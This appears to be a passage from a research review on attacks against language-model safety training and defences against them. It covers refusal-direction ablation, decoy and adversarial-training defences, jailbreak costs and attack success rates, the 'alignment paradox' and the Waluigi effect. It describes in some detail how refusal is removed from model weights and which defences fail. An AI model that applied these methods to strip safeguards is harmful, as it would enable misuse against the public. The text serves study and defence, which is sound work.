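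*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the model's refusal mechanism unchanged and distorts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. An attacker finds this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, so the method rewires a few little-used neurons to add a large, irrelevant signal whenever a request looks harmful. If harmful requests normally move the activations by 3 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds 30 along a perpendicular one, the attacker measures (3, 30), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Removing the measured direction then leaves 99% of any refusal signal that a later layer writes.

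The decoy in this method grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal. If it always grew in proportion to the signal, the two would form a single vector and the attacker would remove both. The decoy has to be optimised for each model. On Llama 3 8B, optimised decoys cut the success of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, while random ones cut it only to 72.3%. Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one processor, but finding good settings takes several runs.

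*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal by replacing it with random patterns and adjusting later parts of the network to read them. This improved refusal after ablation by 14.7 points on Gemma 2 9B but only 2.2 on Llama 3 8B. A third kind of decoy is meant to work after an attacker has removed refusal. According to Young, it makes the altered model answer most hazardous requests with false information.

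Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to remove the signal that attackers measure. For readings along the refusal direction, they define separability as

d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

With means of 8 and 3 and variances of 1, d is 25 / 2, or 12.5. If training moves the means to 6 and 5, d falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily. INSEP trains the model to lower d while keeping its original refusals and answers to harmless requests. To do both, the model has to recognise harm in some way that a difference of averages doesn't capture. INSEP had the best average score among seven defences on eight models, but its developers chose how to score the defences and didn't include the decoy method in the comparison.

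Hiding the refusal direction may also hurt defenders, because a developer who uses it to detect harmful requests relies on the same separation that INSEP reduces.

### When robustness doesn't carry over

Most of these defences assume a particular way of removing refusal. Muhamed and colleagues tested several of them on Llama 3 8B against standard ablation, an automated tool that searches for the best weight edit, and repeated ablation, which remeasures the direction after each removal. The last two columns give the highest success rate the attack reached.

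| Defence | Answers harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Standard ablation | Automated weight edit | Repeated ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | – |
| LAT | 20.8% | 6.8% | 82.3% | – |
| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Circuit Breakers | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| RepBend | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

ReFAT almost defeated standard ablation but gave hardly any protection against the automated edit, even though both attacks remove refusal directions. RepBend, which reshapes a model's activations through fine-tuning, did best against the automated edit. But it did poorly on Mistral 7B, where standard ablation still succeeded 81% of the time. Every defence that the researchers put through repeated ablation eventually failed on more than half of the requests. (The decoy result in that column comes from a version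 with more varied decoys.)

The figures for LAT also differ sharply between studies. Yu and colleagues found that ablation succeeded 45% of the time against a published LAT version of Llama 3 8B, which answered 98% of the harmless prompts. Muhamed and colleagues report 6.8% and 20.8% for the same two measures. The teams may have tested different releases, and they implemented ablation differently. A model that refuses almost everything will also look robust, so the column on harmless prompts matters.

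Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a wider gap between defences against fine-tuning and defences against ablation. They tested five methods designed to stop people from fine-tuning safety out of a model. One of them, TAR, simulates such fine-tuning during its own training. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues also tested their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates ablation. The table shows most of the results on Llama 3.1 8B:

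| Defence | Success of harmful fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The defences against fine-tuning still let ablation succeed on 79% to 98% of requests. ART reduced the success of ablation but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR helped against both attacks but did not come close to stopping either.

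These rates are the attacker's best case, because the researchers edited the model in up to 96 ways and counted a request as fulfilled if any version answered it. In a related test on SEAM, a single edit chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, while at least one of the 96 succeeded on 73%. The rates also depend on the judge. With a different judge and set-up, ablation succeeded against TAR on only 26% of requests from the same benchmark, compared with 85% for the undefended model. However, TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 68% to 47%.

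*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This may be a deeper reason why robustness fails to carry over. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on methods included in their training, but often worse than chance on a method left out of it.

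This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks share a single mechanism, but both could be partly right. Yu and colleagues measured the average shift each attack causes, and attacks with the same average shift can still differ in the details that decide whether a particular prompt works. The direction they used is also the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may combine the separate signals for harm and refusal that other researchers have found.

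Like attribute classifiers, the probes can be used for both attack and defense. Steering activations toward the probes' prediction of a successful attack nearly doubled the attack success rate, and steering away from it protected models about as well as safety fine-tuning.

### Triggers and unwanted traits

Developers have also borrowed from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. BackdoorAlign, a 2024 method for companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models, uses a trigger to restore safety. The company adds a few examples of refusals to the customer's data, each starting with a secret string, and later puts the same string before every conversation. The customer's data may teach the model to comply with harmful requests, but the model also learns to refuse them when the string is present. In reported tests, as few as 11 refusal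 examples brought safety back to about its original level. The method only works if the company controls the prompt and keeps the string secret.

Inoculation prompting, which two research teams described in 2025, similarly ties an unwanted trait to a prompt. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait to the training data, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In one demonstration, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

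The method works because training changes a model in proportion to how badly the model predicts the data. For a token with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient pushes the token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the model gives a token showing the trait a probability of 0.05 normally and 0.90 when instructed to show the trait. The push is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Since the instruction already makes the trait likely, training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The instruction has no such effect on other patterns in the data, so the model still learns those.

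Preventative steering does the same thing with activations. Researchers introduced it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Suppose the training data would move a model's activations by 5 along the sycophancy direction. If the developer adds a vector of length 4 during training, the weights only need to supply the other 1, which is the shift that remains once the developer removes the vector. A vector of length 6 would leave the model at −1, less sycophantic than before training. In practice, training affects more than one direction, which may be why the side effects on refusal differ so much between vectors.

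Both methods require the developer to know which trait to expect. An instruction or vector that doesn't produce the trait before training can't account for it during training. An inoculated model may still show the trait when a user asks for it.

### Who gains more from attack research

Nobody has directly measured whether attack research helps defenders as much as attackers, but the evidence suggests that it depends on who holds the model's weights.

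Companies that host their models probably gain more from these methods than they lose. They can retrain a model, add a defensive prompt or use a secret trigger, while an attacker can usually only send text. ReFAT reduced the success of several prompt-based attacks with little extra computation, and it appeared within months of the refusal direction paper it builds on. Few of these defences work equally well against every attack, but a company can retrain its model when someone finds a new attack.

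For open-weight models, attackers probably gain more than defenders. A developer has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then study the model for as long as they like. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy of it from before the defence. The second assumption fails for Llama 3, because the undefended weights are public. A published attack also works on models people have already downloaded, while a new defence can only protect later releases.

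There is also little sign that these defences have made released models consistently harder to attack. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models. After direction-based ablation, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. With a more flexible method that doesn't depend on a refusal direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young didn't test whether the developers had used any of these defences, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the defences would work.

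Kuo and colleagues argue that any defence that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model will remain exploitable. If they are right, better simulated attacks can make open-weight models harder to misuse, but a lasting solution would have to remove that knowledge.

A successful defence would also prevent some legitimate changes, such as removing refusals for legal work. Yu and colleagues warn that an operator could use adversarial training to suppress any content it dislikes, harmful or not. The training needs only examples of requests to refuse, which the operator chooses.

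## The argument that better alignment makes a model easier to turn

The experiments on emulated disalignment gave limited support to the backfire claim, that better alignment makes a reversed model more harmful. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on any one method. It is an opinion article, which *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published in 2025. It has two premises and a conclusion:

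1. Alignment sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad, because avoiding bad behaviour requires some way of telling it from good behaviour.
2. The sharper this distinction is, and the less it is mixed up with everything else the model has learned, the easier it is to invert without disturbing the rest.
3. Better alignment may therefore make a model easier to misalign.

West and Aydin use "misalign" to mean realigning a model to opposing values, whichever side those values are on. Their conclusion is about how easily someone can turn a model, not how harmful the model is afterwards, which is the subject of the backfire claim. A model could be very easy to turn and still end up no more harmful than its base model.

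### Three ways to turn a model

In the first case, an attacker adds a steering vector to the model's internal states, for example to turn a neutral answer about Vladimir Putin into a favourable one. West and Aydin suggest that strong alignment cleanly separates the states that lead to favourable answers from those that lead to neutral ones, so the same vector works on almost any prompt. With weak alignment the states overlap, and the vector often fails. They illustrate this with a drawing rather than measurements.

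In the second case, a long enough prompt can amplify any tendency to misbehave that remains after training, so a developer would want to reduce that tendency to zero. But if the first premise is right, reducing it also sharpens the distinction that a jailbreak exploits.

In the third case, the attacker leaves the aligned model unchanged and uses a second model, a "value editor", to rewrite its answers. To train the editor, the attacker needs pairs of texts that differ only in their values. An aligned model may refuse to slant a neutral text, but it will usually make a slanted text neutral, and the attacker can use those pairs to train the editor to turn the neutral version into the slanted one. West and Aydin imagine a government that can't afford to build its own chatbot and instead offers a website that forwards questions to a foreign one and edits the replies.

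### A theorem about prompts

For the second case, West and Aydin cite a proof by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The proof treats a model's distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad component to

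α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt far more typical of the bad component therefore shifts the model toward it. The number β measures how distinguishable the components are, as a lower bound on the average KL divergence between them per sentence. Each sentence drawn from the bad component typically multiplies that component's odds by at least e^β, which is about 148 when β = 5. At that rate, a bad component that starts with odds of one in a million reaches odds of about 3 to 1 after three sentences.

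The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and assumes that the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. It then guarantees that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

With ε = 0.01, the formula gives these lengths:

| Weight of the bad component, α | Distinguishability, β | Prompt length in sentences |
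|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 5 | 4.0 |
| One in a billion | 5 | 5.3 |
| One in a billion | 10 | 2.7 |

Making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only about a third, and doubling β more than cancels that increase. The theorem therefore supports the paradox only if alignment raises β fast enough to outweigh the fall in α. Wolf and colleagues call the effect of α a silver lining, because it means that a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to attack. They conjecture that safety training also raises β, but leave the question open. The work therefore establishes less than West and Aydin suggest when they cite it as theoretical and empirical evidence for their dilemma.

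The theorem's assumptions also limit what it proves about real models. A non-zero α is easy to accept, since softmax never gives a permitted token a probability of exactly zero. It is much harder to show that a real network contains a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good component no matter how long the prompt gets. The proof also constructs its prompt by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model.

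In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in for that component, a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Text from the copy made the original model disagreeable within a few sentences, close to the three predicted by a curve fitted to the data. They got similar results for opposition to immigration. A model can express either attitude in one sentence, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. Working instructions for something dangerous require knowledge and many correct steps, and no prompt can draw out knowledge that the model lacks.

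The theorem also does not cover a filter that can block every reply. It does cover a service that generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one. This selection lengthens the required prompt by log(n)/β, which is less than one sentence for 100 replies and β = 5.

### Where the distinction comes from

The best evidence for the first premise is an estimate by Wolf and colleagues that β was about five times larger for the aligned Llama 2 model than for its base model, on both behaviours. The estimate is only a rough guide, because they fitted a line to the start of a curve and used a fine-tuned model in place of the bad component. If it is accurate, an increase that large would outweigh an enormous fall in α. They also found that the base model needed little provocation to misbehave, so a higher β doesn't mean the aligned model was easier to turn overall.

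Other evidence suggests that models learn much of the distinction before safety training begins. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. Models that saw more of it became better at classifying toxicity and represented it in a way that was less entangled with other things. They also wrote more toxic text before detoxification, but detoxification methods worked better on them. Here the distinction became clearer because of toxic data rather than better alignment, and this made it easier for developers to reduce the model's toxicity.

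An aligned model can tell aligned behavior from misaligned behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions about how an AI should behave. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which answer a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99% of the time. The researchers ran this test to check that their questions were clear, and it doesn't show at which stage of training the model learned the difference. A model that couldn't make this distinction would be of little use for moderating content or finding faults in other models.

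A later study suggests that safety training may matter less for teaching a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones than for connecting that distinction to refusal. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) wanted a vector that would make a base model refuse harmful requests. Comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests didn't work, because the base model answered both kinds, so they had to compare good and bad replies instead. In an aligned model, comparing requests does produce a vector that controls refusal. Refusal ablation breaks the connection between the distinction and refusal, so the attack could work even if safety training left the distinction no sharper than before.

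### Whether a clear distinction is easy to invert

The same 2024 study also provides a formula for the second premise. Suppose that a harmful answer scores +1 and a refusal −1, and that B₀ is the model's average score before steering. Wolf and colleagues prove that steering toward harmful answers with strength r gives an average score of at least

tanh(Δλ · r + arctanh(B₀))

The margin Δ measures how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer in the model's last layer, and λ is a constant that depends on the model. Their second theorem concerns helpfulness, which they define as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. They model the effect of steering on such questions as random noise, and show that for small doses the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of r. Doubling a small dose roughly doubles the effect on the intended behaviour and quadruples the loss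 of helpfulness.

An attacker who wants harmful answers at least half the time needs a strength of −arctanh(B₀) / (Δλ):

| Harmful answers before steering | Separation, Δλ | Strength that guarantees 50% | Loss of helpfulness relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

The second row shows a better-aligned model with the same separation as the first, and turning it takes more force and does more damage. It becomes easier to turn only if training also increases the separation by a factor of more than 2.1. As with prompts, the paradox depends on which of two effects of alignment is larger, and neither theorem shows which is.

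The theorem also can't show whether separability makes inversion easier, because it assumes that the steering vector separates the answers. Wolf and colleagues checked its predictions in both directions, by steering the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers and the aligned version toward them. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average score from negative to positive in every case, with a moderate loss on knowledge questions. The curves had the predicted shape, but the theory was less accurate about the size of the trade-off. Fitting the curves required values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements gave 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare models with different amounts of safety training, which a test of the paradox would need.

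Steering experiments give mixed support for the second premise. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between examples with and without a behaviour didn't predict how well steering produced it (correlation −0.045). This is limited evidence against the paradox because they compared different behaviours in one model, while the paradox is about one behaviour in models with more or less alignment. Also, the two sets of examples can overlap a lot despite a large average gap if the examples vary widely.

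Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that inversion leaves the rest of the model undisturbed. When steered toward traits such as deception and power-seeking, the model scored 71.3 out of 100 for showing the trait, hardly more than the 69.4 it scored when told to show it. Across all behaviours, steering cut coherence from about 88 to 49. That average includes all their trials, so a carefully chosen steering strength would probably reduce coherence less.

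*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports a more basic problem, that a direction can detect a behaviour very well yet steer the model away from it. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had a detection score of 0.97, meaning it ranked a random wealth-seeking example above a random contrasting one 97% of the time. Yet adding it made the model's answers steadily less wealth-seeking. The researchers selected 45 vectors because they showed this reversal, three for each combination of three models and five behaviours, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is. Each vector also came from a single attention head, which is a small part of a layer.

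This shows that a vector can separate good from bad without controlling which one the model produces. That gives a developer little protection, because an attacker with the weights can try both signs. Torop and colleagues could also tell with 82% accuracy whether a vector worked backwards by measuring its effect on later parts of the network, without generating any text. Correcting the signs improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 tests. They also cite a 2025 study by Braun and colleagues that found steering mostly backfires on individual prompts when the vector separates examples poorly. That result favours the second premise, because it means a cleaner distinction makes steering more reliable.

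However, reliable steering helps developers as well as attackers. Li and Kasneci were able to repair harmful steering vectors because the damaging part could largely be separated from the useful part. If safety training does make good and bad easier to separate, developers also get better detectors and more precise corrections.

### Whether the turned model is worse than the base model

Even if alignment made a model easier to turn, this would help an attacker only if the result were more harmful than a base model that anyone can download. Emulated disalignment did produce output more harmful than the base model's.

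For refusal ablation and most jailbreaks, however, what the model learned in pretraining and its ability to follow instructions limit what an attacker can get from it. A turned model can be more useful to an attacker than a raw base model, but that is because of the helpfulness training that typically accompanies safety training, not the safety training itself.

The comparison with a base model also assumes that someone has released one. If a company offers only a hosted, aligned model, turning that model may be attackers' only way to use its abilities. That makes a successful attack more valuable, but the attack would be just as valuable if the model were poorly aligned.

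### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) had posted an informal version of the paradox online in March 2023. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that training a model to have a desirable property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit. The effect is named after Waluigi, Luigi's rival in Nintendo's video games. Nardo describes a chatbot as a mixture of characters that fit the conversation so far, some sincerely well behaved and others only pretending to be. Wolf and colleagues cite the post as an intuitive version of their own mixture.

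Nardo offers three explanations. People tend to write down rules in places where others break them, so a stated rule makes a violation more likely to follow. Stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits. Finally, specifying a character takes a lot of information, but then specifying its opposite takes very little, because only the signs of the traits change. The last explanation is close to West and Aydin's second premise.

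The post conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the bad character, because rude behaviour rules out a sincerely polite character, while polite behaviour is consistent with a rude character who is pretending. Readers objected that this misapplies Bayes' rule. Suppose the good character always gives answer A, the bad one gives A half the time and B otherwise, and both start out equally likely. Each A then doubles the odds of the good character, so after ten A's they are 1,024 to 1. At the outset, the chance of ever seeing a B is at most 50%, however long the conversation runs.

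Others defended the conjecture by arguing that a model can consider only a limited amount of text, so evidence of good behaviour eventually drops out. The bad character's probability therefore never reaches zero, they argued, and a switch must eventually come. Nardo accepted part of the criticism and conceded that the switch isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

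Another reader challenged the claim that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, arguing that training strengthens only behaviour that occurs during training, so a hidden character that never affects a reply gets no special advantage over a sincere one. The main real-world example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile in some conversations in early 2023. The same reader pointed out that Bing's behaviour would be poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does if, as rumoured, Bing had received little or none.

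*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) raises an objection that also applies to the alignment paradox. Training for a desirable property shouldn't make its opposite easier to elicit if the property is simple and the pretraining data already contains both. Kindness and cruelty are both common in books and online, so a model doesn't need safety training to learn what cruelty is. The sign-flipping argument is more plausible for an elaborate character that training had to build from scratch.

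### Making values harder to separate

Developers can respond to the paradox by filtering some dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. If a model never learned how to make a weapon, reversing its values can't supply the missing knowledge. Filtering works less well against political slant or cruelty, which need no special knowledge. The experiments with toxic pretraining data also suggest that removing too much bad text can make a trait harder for the developer to control.

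Another reply is to make good behaviour harder to isolate, as defences that spread refusal across many tokens do. West and Aydin make a more ambitious proposal with colleagues in a follow-up article, *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). They want to build in values from the first token of pretraining instead of adding them at the end. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator, who reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and moves from simple ideas to hard moral questions. They expect this to tie knowledge, skills and values together so closely that an attacker can't easily change the values and keep the rest.

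The proposal is untested. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to choose a set of values at the start, and that customers might find such a model harder to adapt. Existing aligned models would have to rewrite an enormous amount of text, so the new model would inherit their values, including any mistakes. If the method worked as intended, the developer would also find those mistakes harder to correct, because values that resist an attacker's changes would probably resist the developer's too.

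None of this would stop a value editor, which works outside the aligned model. West and Aydin acknowledge this and take it as a sign of how hard the paradox is to escape. But it is weak evidence that alignment itself makes a model vulnerable. An editor could slant a newspaper article or an encyclopedia entry in the same way, and nobody would conclude that accuracy makes journalism easier to corrupt. Better alignment may give the attacker cleaner training pairs and more reliable text to edit, though West and Aydin report no measurements of either. The editor is also of little use when the aligned model refuses, because a refusal contains no harmful instructions to restore. The editor would have to supply them itself, and an attacker with an editor capable of that wouldn't need the aligned model.

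## What attacks cost and who has the access to run them

An attacker needs access to the model, some computing power and enough skill to carry out the attack. One claim is that progress in steering lowers these requirements. Attackers could already repeat a request, reword it or fine-tune the model, so testing this claim means comparing steering with those methods.

### Costs paid once and costs paid per request

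Zhao and colleagues, who developed weak-to-strong jailbreaking, estimated the minimum number of forward and backward passes through the network that different attacks need. A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass computes gradients. They count writing a whole reply as one forward pass.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the prompts | about 10 | 0 | Text access |
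| Trying several sampling settings | about 10 | 0 | Control of the settings and system prompt |
| Prompt search with gradients | about 1,000 | about 100 | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | about 100 | The weights |
| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | 1 | 0 | The logits |

Their own attack looks cheapest, but its zero leaves out the fine-tuning of the small unsafe model. The table also mixes costs that an attacker pays once with costs that recur. If F is the one-off cost, c the cost of running each request and n the number of requests, then

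cost per request = F / n + c

Almost all the computing time for refusal ablation, which isn't in the table, falls under F. Young timed automated refusal removal on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, using one H200, a data-centre processor. Finding a good edit took a median of 18 minutes with methods that remove a refusal direction, and 81 minutes with a more flexible method. Spread over 1,000 requests, 18 minutes is about one second each. GCG took about 20 minutes to find a prompt for a single request to a 7-billion-parameter model, and COLD-Attack took about as long on an older processor. At that rate, 1,000 requests would take one processor about two weeks.

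For someone who holds the weights, ablation takes far less work than searching for a new prompt each time. Its advantage over fine-tuning is smaller. Zhao and colleagues note that about 100 harmful examples can almost destroy a model's safety training, but they consider fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model too demanding for many attackers. Young, however, cites 2023 work that efficiently undid Llama 2 70B's safety training by training a small set of added weights. The main advantage of ablation over fine-tuning is that the attacker does not have to collect harmful answers or run the training.

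Repeating a request, if it works, takes less computation than optimizing or rewriting the prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compares the arithmetic operations used by each approach on Llama 3.1 8B. One step of GCG's search takes about 330 trillion operations, one of PAIR's rewriting steps takes 97 trillion, and sampling a 256-token reply takes 3.8 trillion. Fifty replies to the same prompt therefore take about 190 trillion operations, less than two thirds of a single GCG step, and a search needs many steps.

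Someone attacking a hosted model doesn't have to supply the computing power, but the provider can impose quotas, notice repeated harmful requests and suspend the account. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 11 attacks under the same limit of 100 calls to the target model for each of 200 harmful requests. None of the attacks used the target's weights or activations. Averaged over five models, random variations of the request succeeded 81.3% of the time, more often than six of the seven methods in which a language model wrote the prompts. The best set of handwritten templates succeeded 90.7% of the time with at most eight calls per request.

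The ranking depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the model-written methods had a higher success rate than random variation after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). On GPT-4o, the only hosted model in this comparison, random variation succeeded 54.5% of the time, and five of the seven model-written methods did better. The most successful of the seven averaged 98.7% with 3.9 calls to the target, but it made many more calls to the model writing its prompts. That model was a small one from 2024, so a stronger one might change the ranking again.

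These results count against the cost claim for hosted models. An attacker limited to text can't use a steering vector, and handwritten templates did better than most of the automated methods. The evidence is less clear for attackers with access to the weights. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports that an attack on a 70-billion-parameter model's activations needed about as much total computing per success as prompt-based attacks, or less.

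### Removing refusal from newer models

The low cost of attacking old models wouldn't matter much if newer ones resisted the same edits. The developer of the more flexible method had reported that removing a refusal direction increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models.

He gave every method the same number of search trials and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's output on harmless prompts. He then sent the edited models 972 harmful prompts that had played no part in the search, and used WildGuard to count refusals. The three direction-based methods estimate one or more refusal directions and remove them. The optimisation-based method doesn't look for a direction, and instead adjusts the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. The table shows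 how many percentage points more refusal the newer model had, along with the lowest refusal rate that any of these methods reached on each model. (The direction-based average for the small Qwen pair includes a fourth method.)

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After optimisation-based edit | Lowest rate, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
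| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

Young predicted that the newer model would keep more refusal under every method, but this held for none of the four larger pairs. The OLMo pair came closest to the developer's account. Before editing, its two models refused about equally often. Direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer model, but the optimisation-based edit did not.

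An attacker needs only one method to work, so the lowest refusal rates matter most for the cost claim. These rates rose in all three Qwen and OLMo pairs, barely changed for Mistral and fell sharply for Gemma. Before editing, the newer models refused between 74% and 90% of the prompts. After the most effective edit, none refused more than 18%.

Several things besides better safety training could explain the uneven results. Some of the newer models refused more before the edit, so they still refused more after it. In the Gemma and OLMo models, each layer rescales its output after the point where the edit applies, which lets part of the refusal direction through. When Young corrected one method for this, refusal fell on all four models, but Gemma 4 lost 21 points of average ability. Later layers may also partly restore what an edit removes, though he didn't measure this.

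The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 himself, all requests for malicious code. On these, direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one, while on the public prompts they left 6.8 points less. One edit of Gemma 4 also left refusal slightly above its original level. Someone who had tested only that edit would have concluded that the model was highly resistant, although another method removed nearly all of its refusals.

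The study's main weakness is that Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When he repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. He modelled this variation in two ways, and in both, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was clearly larger than the noise. He also took only one reply per prompt, with the models' reasoning switched off. The models in each pair differ in size and design as well as age.

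Young's search budget was also modest, so an attacker could achieve better rates. He tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his, and its average ability score was within a point of the original model's. Once someone has published a model like this, anyone with a computer large enough to run it can download it, without running the search or having the skill to do so.

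### What steering adds to prompting and fine-tuning

For most purposes, asking a model to do something works better than steering it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making two Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

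score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any measure scores 0. This scoring penalises steering that forces the concept into an answer but makes the answer less coherent.

Across 500 concepts, prompting scored an average of 0.894, and two light forms of fine-tuning averaged 0.741 and 0.615. The best steering method, which learns its vector from labelled examples, scored 0.543. A steering vector made by subtracting averages, the kind used for refusal, scored 0.239, and features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the subtraction method's score stayed about the same.

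Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut these results. When they used supervised data to choose and label the features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as the weaker of the two fine-tuning methods. That is a large improvement, but this fine-tuning method was well behind prompting in the original comparison.

*AxBench* didn't test harmful requests. A model will mention a bridge when asked to, so steering adds little there. But safety training makes the model refuse some instructions, which gives an attacker a reason to change its activations instead. Refusal also seems unusually easy to control with a single vector. Steering could therefore be effective at removing refusals even if it is a poor general tool.

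Fine-tuning is a stronger alternative because it also overrides refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B directly on harmful data and compared it with the original model under their weak-to-strong attack. Direct fine-tuning succeeded on 93.7% of AdvBench requests and the attack on 99.4%, with average harm scores of 3.73 and 3.85. On a second dataset, the harm scores were further apart, at 3.47 and 4.29. On Vicuna 13B, direct fine-tuning had the slightly higher harm score on AdvBench. An attacker who can already fine-tune the large model therefore gains little or a moderate amount from the weak-to-strong attack, depending on the test.

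All these figures measure how harmful a reply looks, but a model that complies may still be unable to help. Young cites a study in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study he cites, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their success rate depended on model size. In his own experiment, about two thirds of the replies that weren't refusals hit the length limit, so the judge often saw only the beginning of an answer.

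Some jailbreaks also make a model less capable. Young cites an experiment in which jailbreaking models trained to refuse harmless topics cut the accuracy of their answers by up to 92%. His own edits changed average scores on five capability tests by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The models and tests differed, but the results suggest that a careful edit has an advantage over a contorted prompt because it preserves most of the model's existing ability, though neither method adds new ability.

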